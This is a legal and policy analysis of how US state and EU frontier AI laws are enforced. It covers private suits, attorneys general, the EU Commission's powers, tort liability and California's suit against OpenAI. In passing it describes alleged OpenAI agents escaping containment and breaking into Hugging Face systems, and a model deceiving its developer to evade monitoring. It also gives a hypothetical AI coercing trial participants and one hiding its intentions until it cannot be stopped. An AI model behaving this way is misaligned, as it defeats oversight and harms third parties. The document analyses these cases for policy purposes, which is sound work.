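A rule allowing only one case per violation, like the first-to-file rule for qui tam suits, prevents multiple plaintiffs from collecting for the same act. But a developer could get a friendly plaintiff to sue first and settle for a small sum, so a judge or public official has to check settlements.

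Secret settlements bring back the blackmail problem in Hanson's scheme. California requires private enforcers to report the terms of every Proposition 65 settlement to the attorney general, who publishes them. A judge has to approve a settlement only if the plaintiff has filed suit, so the parties can avoid that check by settling after the notice but before filing. A settlement over dangerous AI work should at least require the developer to stop, and the court would have to keep security details and trade secrets confidential.

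### Suing over a risk

US federal courts also require standing, meaning plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages over the false information. The risk that a business might one day see the others' reports was not enough, and the court compared them to a woman who drives near a reckless driver but gets home safely.

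A neighbour of an AI lab who sued for damages over an illegal but harmless training run would probably fail for the same reason. A plaintiff could still seek an injunction, because the court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent the harm. The plaintiff would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was likely and imminent enough, and that the danger to them personally made their claim more than a general complaint on behalf of humanity.

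Congress cannot solve this by declaring that every violation injures everyone. It could use qui tam, because the private party then sues over the government's injury.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury. Illinois lets people sue over a violation of their biometric privacy rights without showing any further harm, and California's Proposition 65 lets anyone sue in the public interest. A state could therefore allow its residents to sue over a forbidden training run before it harmed anybody, though not every state would. California voters decided in 2004 that private plaintiffs under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. In 2022 a Texas judge dismissed one of the few suits brought under SB 8, which lets almost anyone sue over a prohibited abortion, because the plaintiff had suffered no injury.

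### The dispute over AI bills

Goldberg and Hansen, who work for a law firm that defends companies, call private suits that do not depend on harm "vigilante actions". Their best argument is that officials can use judgment. When an AI system causes an error, the fault may lie with the developer, the business that deployed it or the user, and an official can investigate before deciding whether anyone deserves a fine. A lawyer paid for each violation has a reason to sue first. As evidence that officials can do better, they cite California's privacy law. In 2021 Bonta reported that 75% of the businesses his office had notified of a violation had fixed it.

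But they go further and argue that nobody should face penalties over the use of AI without proof of malice and specific harm. If legislators also applied that test to training, even a public prosecutor could not penalise a reckless run until after a disaster. They also say little about violations that officials never pursue.

Defenders of private suits mainly point to that omission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, has long argued that attorneys general cannot pursue every violation of a privacy law, so people should be able to sue for themselves. California's legislators made the same argument about workplaces. *Mapping AI Policy*, which takes no side, also warns that rules may go unenforced if the responsible agency is missing or underfunded. Bonta may be the most persuasive defender, because he has seen the abuses of Proposition 65 and chose to supervise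 private suits more tightly instead of trying to abolish them.

The argument about staff is weaker for frontier AI than for chemicals. Proposition 65 applies to very many shops, restaurants and manufacturers, whereas a small expert office could watch the few companies that train the most capable models. Private suits would help more if that office were unwilling to act. Even then, outsiders would need enough evidence to start a case before a court could order the developer to hand over documents.

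Legislators have mostly not let private parties enforce laws on frontier AI. The state attorney general enforces the safety duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and would have enforced those in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Stortz, Callen and Love explain in *Litigation Minute* that Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI also expressly ruled out private suits. Bills in Oklahoma and Rhode Island that would have let people sue over discriminatory AI failed the same year.

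Laws about particular injuries, by contrast, have allowed private suits. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue over AI tools whose main purpose is to copy their voice or likeness without permission. A week after Goldberg and Hansen's paper appeared, California enacted SB 243, which covers chatbots that imitate human companions. Users harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). New Hampshire lets a child or parent sue a chatbot operator for the same minimum but does not expressly provide for legal fees, as Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability Raise Insurance Risks* notes. The lack of a fee provision makes small cases less attractive to lawyers. Oregon and Washington have since passed chatbot laws that also allow private suits, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

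*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up lobbying group Engine, warns that Oregon's law invites bad-faith claims against small companies. That fear has some basis, since PYMNTS reports that the law sets damages at $1,000 per violation without defining a violation. If each unlawful message counts as one, a conversation with 50 of them could cost a company $50,000. Illinois had the same problem with fingerprint scans.

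A 2026 Vermont privacy bill would require consumers to notify the attorney general and send the company a demand letter before suing, and would exempt companies with revenue below $25 million, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. The exemption protects small firms from lawyers looking for quick settlements. A similar exemption would be riskier in a law on dangerous AI, because a new company can train a powerful model with investors' money before it has any revenue.

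## Regulators and attorneys general: their powers, their record and protections against misuse

In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general (the state's chief lawyer) can sue a developer for civil penalties under the state's frontier AI law, and a court then decides whether to impose them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can investigate a developer, rule that it broke the law and fine it. A court reviews the decision if the developer challenges it.

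| Law | Enforcer | Main powers | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Sue for penalties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general; new state office for filings | Sue for penalties; the office writes rules | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for filing failures | 1 January 2027 |
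| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney general; emergency management agency for filings | Sue for penalties; the agency collects filings and fees | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | Demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

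The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share much of their wording with the Californian law archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All three cover models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. They impose the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

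A large developer breaks the three laws by failing to publish or report required information, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or not following its own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. None of the laws bans a training run on the grounds that the model would be dangerous.

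Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers. A start-up with a powerful model and little revenue could therefore mislead the public without facing these penalties, although general laws against deception might still apply.

The European fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3%, it is €15 million for a developer with a turnover of €500 million and €600 million for one with €20 billion. In the earlier example, deterring a company with a 30% chance of being caught took a fine of more than $1 billion. California's attorney general would have to prove 1,000 separate violations to reach that sum, and SB 53 leaves open whether a failure that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

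New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the state cannot refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so the penalty for a 90-day training run would be $90,000. Even with a $1 million penalty on top, a company that expected to gain $300 million would lose less than 1% of that gain.

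### How a case proceeds in California

SB 53 gives the state several sources of evidence. A developer has to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees with safety duties can go to the attorney general, and members of the public can report incidents to the office.

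The attorney general then decides whether to investigate. California law lets the office subpoena documents and witnesses before it sues, so it can start without a complete case. If it sues, a court decides whether the developer broke the law and sets a penalty based on the severity of the violation.

In New York, incident reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that an earlier version of the act would have sent safety reports to the attorney general. Under the final version, the office only has to consider passing reports on to the attorney general. If it passed on half of the reports that deserved a lawsuit and the attorney general pursued half of those, only a quarter would lead to one. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring developers to report incidents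 to both a state agency and the attorney general.

### How a case proceeds in the European Union

Only the Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and it delegates the work to its AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. The Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement starts a year later for models on the market before August 2025.

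The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can begin by asking for documents. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which capabilities the inspectors are testing.

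If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission makes this request. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine.

Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it the preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, except for some confidential ones that only outside lawyers and experts may see. The Commission must then find that the developer broke the law intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the fine to reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce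 or increase it.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

If a model threatens serious damage to health or safety and there is initial evidence of a violation, the Commission can, even before it opens formal proceedings, issue an emergency order to keep the model off the European market. The 21-day minimum for a reply to preliminary findings does not apply to these orders. This power is the strongest in the four laws and the easiest to misuse against a company. But it concerns the sale or release of a model, and the listed measures do not expressly include an order to stop training one.

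### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI's safety framework ranks models by the danger they pose, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first the company rated "high" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework required extra safeguards to keep a model at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without them.

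OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was completely unambiguous.

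The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors often give this answer, since a public investigation can damage a company that turns out to be innocent. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the office is investigating a complaint carefully or has never opened it. The Midas Project could not bring its own suit over the alleged breach.

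A court would have to decide separately whether OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and whether it failed to follow its own framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about safety if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading could therefore protect its public statements but would not settle the second question, although it might reduce the penalty. If OpenAI lost on both, and each counted as one violation, it would owe at most $2 million.

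The dispute also shows a weakness in letting developers write the rules that bind them. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every new model for a month, while another promises to "consider" outside testing. If both skip the tests, only the first has broken its framework. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little and phrase it vaguely. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he called SB 53's standard low. New York requires a little more, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

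### Why the Hugging Face attack reportedly fell outside the law

California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. People expect a frontier AI law to cover this kind of event. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

The explanation lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

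- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

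The reported harm was to computer systems, with no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The attorney general would therefore have had to rely on deception, showing that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. But OpenAI could not have relied with confidence on the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because a test of hacking skills is not obviously such a test. Politico's reading is plausible, but no court has to adopt it.

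SB 53 might still apply because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework before the attack, the attorney general could have sued without proving any harm.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that escaped and copied itself onto rented computers without breaking into anyone's systems. The state's legislative session was in its final days, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

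### Staff, skills and money

SB 53 creates no specialist enforcement unit, charges developers no fee and gives the attorney general no power to test a model. The attorney general's office has to find technical experts and pay them from its existing budget. If it spent $3 million on a case about one violation, it would recover at most $1 million in penalties. Unlike the bounty hunters in Polinsky's model, a public office can afford to lose money on a case, but it still has to justify the cost against its other work.

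New York and Illinois make large developers share the cost of administering the law. As a hypothetical example, if New York's new office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. The industry could easily fund a serious regulator this way. The New York office can also write rules and require more reporting. It belongs to a department known for aggressive cybersecurity examinations, and PYMNTS expects it to review documents closely and perhaps negotiate orders that change how companies operate.

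Illinois gave the same kind of work to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will consult the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The agency's emergency planners know how to respond to a disaster, but it will probably have to hire people who can judge whether a model might cause one.

The EU has the widest access to technical help. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides enforcement. It can appoint outside experts to test models. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who is not independent. These checks reduce bias for or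 against the developer, but they shrink an already small pool of experts.

An earlier AI law in New York City shows that enforcement can fail when officials wait for complaints. Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools checked for bias. Braidwood (2026), whose company sells AI products, cites a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". He reports that the city's helpline had misrouted 75% of calls about these tools. Job applicants rarely know that a program has rejected them, so the city could expect few complaints even if the helpline worked perfectly. Outsiders know even less about what happens inside an AI lab.

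### Influence from the companies

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, can begin while legislators are still writing the law. OpenAI strongly opposed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, and did not support SB 53 until he had signed it. It later backed the New York law and, according to the Daily Herald, the Illinois bill, which Anthropic also supported. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state agency, and that they also postponed parts of it to 2028 and ruled out private suits.

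This is weak evidence of capture. Companies also support laws they already comply with, or that would hold back less careful competitors. Illinois legislators kept the annual outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Anthropic's concerns were partly about what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information, which a legislature would have to decide anyway. OpenAI's August 2026 request would have added to its own duties.

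Regulators can also be captured more subtly, by depending on the companies they oversee. Officials who cannot judge a model themselves have to trust the company's tests. The same few people may also move between the regulator and the developers, and an official who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be lenient without the bribes that worried Becker and Stigler.

### Cases that officials never bring

An official who favours a developer can help it by doing nothing, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The California office will publish a yearly summary from January 2027, containing only anonymous, combined figures. If the summary mentions four incidents, readers will not know whether they happened at one company or several, or whether anyone sued.

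The secrecy makes sense because a report might describe a security flaw that criminals could use. But a state could withhold the technical details and still publish how many complaints it received, how many it investigated and why it closed the rest.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. New York and Illinois make the same distinction. An outside group with good evidence therefore has no right to an answer. The EU goes slightly further. When a complaint from a business that builds products on the model leads the Commission to open a case, the Commission must hear that business before closing it. A watchdog like the Midas Project doesn't have this right unless it also builds products on the model.

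Courts seldom help complainants when a federal agency decides not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review such decisions. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its limited resources, and that a refusal to act does not use the state's power against anybody. This reasoning is weaker when inaction could expose the public to a catastrophe, but judges are still badly placed to manage an agency's caseload.

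### Pressure from Washington

Officials enforcing state AI laws may face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. States that do not comply risk losing federal money for broadband, according to Government Technology. The order also required the Justice Department to set up a group of lawyers to challenge state laws in court.

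An executive order does not repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that federal law overrides the state law (pre-emption) or persuade Congress to pass a law that does. PYMNTS expected such challenges to the RAISE Act, which will take effect unless a court blocks it. The threat to funding can work without a court ruling, because a governor may decide that enforcing an AI law is not worth losing broadband money.

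SB 53 also contains an exception that a federal administration friendly to developers could exploit. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a contract that required a developer to keep certain incidents secret might release it from reporting them to California. Military work can provide legitimate reasons for such a term, but the exception could also let a privately negotiated contract weaken state law.

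States can partly make up for a lack of federal enforcement. In Illinois, a developer can report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own rules, but breaking that standard then violates Illinois law. The attorney general could therefore enforce a federal rule even if the federal government chose not to, as McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out.

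### Retaliation against a developer

Officials can also overreach and choose their targets for the wrong reasons. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows how a government can punish an AI company. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

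In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems, and it also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found that Anthropic could probably prove the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the company's challenge. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

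The Defense Department was acting as a customer, not enforcing an AI safety law, and a customer may normally choose another supplier. But a regulator with the power to declare a model dangerous would face the same temptation to punish a critic. Lin's order came about a month after Hegseth's announcement, which is fast for a court but long enough for a company to lose contracts. Anthropic also had unusually good evidence, since officials had attacked it in public. A regulator could be more discreet, for example by inspecting a critic's models every month and a favoured rival's once a year. Each inspection might look reasonable, so the bias would be visible only to someone who compared how the two companies were treated.

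### Protections against misuse

A regulator that publishes its criteria for choosing whom to inspect makes such comparisons possible. It could, for instance, rank developers by computing power and past incidents, and explain any departure from the ranking in writing. A duty to answer complaints would help against the opposite failure, inaction. The attorney general might have 90 days to open an investigation, reject the complaint with reasons or explain a delay. The answer could be withheld from the public if it would alert a suspect. The attorney general's lawyers might respond with standard phrases, so an outside inspector should be able to read a sample of the files.

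When several enforcers have overlapping powers, it is harder for any one of them to protect a company. Suppose three states each have a 30% chance of penalising a guilty developer, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If each state also has a 5% chance of wrongly penalising an innocent developer, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Deterrence depends on the gap between a guilty developer's chance of being penalised and an innocent one's, which grows from 25 percentage points with one state to about 51 with three.

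Those figures are too optimistic for the same reason as the earlier ones on informants: a federal threat to withhold broadband money could discourage all three states at once. Overlap with the EU is more valuable because Washington cannot cut the Commission's budget, although it can apply diplomatic and trade pressure. Overlap also burdens careful developers, who have to answer several sets of questions about the same event. To limit that burden, the three states let developers meet incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one.

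Independent funding protects a regulator from a legislature that wants to cut its budget. New York and Illinois come close to independent funding by charging developers, although a future legislature could repeal the charges. Funding from penalties is more dangerous. In Illinois, penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. If that money can support the office's own work, the attorney general gains from each successful case, much as Hanson's bounty hunters do. The temptation is small with penalties of at most $3 million per violation, but it would matter if a legislature copied the arrangement with fines of $1 billion.

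American courts also limit an agency's power to act as both prosecutor and judge. In 2013 the SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of the SEC's own administrative judges heard the case, and the agency imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Constitution entitled him to a jury trial, because the accusation closely resembled fraud, which juries had traditionally decided, and the penalty was meant to punish.

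The ruling would affect a federal AI regulator such as the department that Sanders and Casar propose. If the regulator sought to fine a developer for lying about a model's safety, the case would resemble Jarkesy's and would probably have to go before a jury. A fine for exceeding a limit on computing power might not require one. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency impose penalties without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules that had no equivalent in older law. The Court did not overrule that decision in Jarkesy's case, but lawyers disagree about how much of it still applies.

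The federal Constitution's right to a civil jury does not bind the states. *Jarkesy* therefore does not stop New York's new office from imposing penalties of $1,000 a day after a hearing, although state constitutions have their own jury rights. California's attorney general has to seek penalties in court anyway.

Jarkesy waited 11 years from the SEC's accusation to the Supreme Court's ruling. Such a delay is tolerable in a dispute over a fine, which a company can pay later with interest. But if the accusation is that a training run is too dangerous to continue, somebody has to be able to stop the run while the case is going on.

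## Courts as enforcers: damages after harm and orders before it

Courts can make a developer pay damages after it has hurt somebody, and a judge can stop a training run during a case by issuing a temporary injunction. Both powers come from general laws on negligence, nuisance and business practices, so they don't depend on an AI regulator or an AI statute. The threat of damages leaves a developer free to choose its own precautions, while an injunction takes away that freedom, sometimes to prevent a harm that would never have happened.

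### When the threat of damages is enough

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when the fear of a lawsuit makes a company careful enough that the state does not need to regulate it in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

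Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than officials do, since it can then pick the cheapest effective precautions. Frontier developers partly fit this description because they have their own test results and know how their safeguards work. But they can be badly wrong about their models. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only when the victim told it, days later. A company that underestimates a risk will take too little care, however large the damages. A regulator that receives reports from several developers may also notice a danger that each of them has missed.

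A company may escape a suit if the harm takes years to appear, affects many people slightly, or is hard to trace. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital may never discover which model the criminal used. If only 30% of victims could identify the developer and beat it in court, the developer would expect to pay for 30% of the harm. California bars defendants that developed an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

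Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend nothing on companies that harm nobody, while a regulator inspects careful companies as well as careless ones. This advantage is small for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and a single lawsuit over a major disaster could occupy courts for years.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Shavell's remaining test, the ability to pay, is the hardest for a frontier developer to pass. Write H for the harm a disaster would do and W for the most the company can pay. If a precaution lowers the chance of disaster by d, the public gains d × H. The company saves only

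d × W

when W is smaller than H, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and three more months of testing would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would cost the company $1 billion and reduce the public's expected loss by 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion, so they are well worth doing. But a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so testing saves it only 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million, and it skips the tests. It would need to be worth at least $200 billion to have a financial reason to test because of damages alone.

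The legal standard affects this figure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. If courts applying negligence count the extra testing as reasonable care, testing removes the company's whole 1% risk of paying damages, not just half of it. A company worth $100 billion would then do the tests. Negligence therefore gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, as long as judges can tell what careful development looks like.

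The largest developers might pass the test in this example. Investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But if the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the same tests would be worth $500 billion to the public and only $5 billion to a trillion-dollar company. Market value also isn't cash that a developer can pay out, and its shares would probably collapse after its model caused a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money.

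Anthropic's IPO filing warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Even an ordinary commercial dispute can exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

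A company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Legislators can respond by requiring minimum capital or insurance, and plaintiffs can sue several related companies at once, but neither step increases the group's total assets.

Shavell thought that many activities need both liability and regulation, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. For AI, damages work well for harms that a developer can pay for and a victim can trace, such as a break-in at another company. They are a poor deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue.

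### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks while they can still afford to. He starts from near misses, such as a case in which an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug. Some of them fall seriously ill. The developer can afford to compensate these patients, but the case suggests that it was willing to deploy a system whose goals it did not control, and a more capable system of that kind might have done far more damage.

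Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. He would base them on the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected when it deployed the system. Write E for that expected harm and q for the chance that the system instead causes a smaller harm for which someone successfully sues. The punitive damages are then

E ÷ q.

By the earlier estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $82 billion. If q is 10%, the punitive damages in the near-miss case come to $820 billion. Before deploying the system, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $820 billion. Its expected payment is $82 billion, which equals the expected cost of the extinction risk it imposes on everyone else.

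Some near misses reveal more about catastrophic risk than others. A self-driving car's failure to recognise a pedestrian, for example, has little to do with the danger of a system escaping human control. Weil would assign more of the punitive damages to cases where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. He would also apply strict liability to advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance.

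American courts would have to change their approach to punitive damages considerably to adopt Weil's proposal. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution. If the patients in the clinical trial received $100 million, the limit would be about $900 million, less than 1/900 of the $820 billion in the example. With the same compensation and q, a court could charge in full only for an extinction risk of up to about one in a billion. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages are for risk, not for past injuries to others, but defendants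 would certainly cite the ruling.

A state legislature could abolish its own requirement of malice, but it could not override the constitutional limits. Someone would also have to estimate E, and experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. A jury that chose one in 10,000 instead of one in a million would raise the damages to $82 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

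Weil's proposal also depends on near misses before a disaster. If a capable system hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped, nobody would have grounds to sue earlier. A developer facing an $820 billion bill would also have a strong reason to conceal an incident or pay the victims to keep quiet. The proposal is most convincing for moderately dangerous systems that fail visibly, as some models already have. For other systems, a court would have to act before anyone was hurt.

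### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a state court in San Francisco to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The suit followed the attack on Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI agents. Bonta's claims about OpenAI's conduct are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

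The suit's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' computers without permission. The law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so it can cover conduct that SB 53 reportedly does not. The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public.

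In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards during some experiments, knew that its models behaved unpredictably, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

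According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. A judge would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each failure was. Eighty escapes in 1,000 tests would be much stronger evidence of poor containment than 80 brief lapses in ten million tests, which might suggest that containment nearly always works.

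The court could obtain that information, because once a suit is under way, a judge can order a party to produce documents and punish a refusal. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. Forcing disclosure may be the most useful thing a court can do in this field, because outsiders see so little of it.

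Bonta is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

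Misleading statements could add many more violations, depending on how a judge counts them. Still, the injunction and the loss of profits are likely to worry OpenAI more than the penalty for any single incident.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Being singled out is a weak legal defence, since a company does not normally escape liability just because its competitors behave the same way. It is a stronger argument about remedies, because an order that slows only OpenAI could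 move customers and investment to companies with the same problem.

### Florida and a product already on sale

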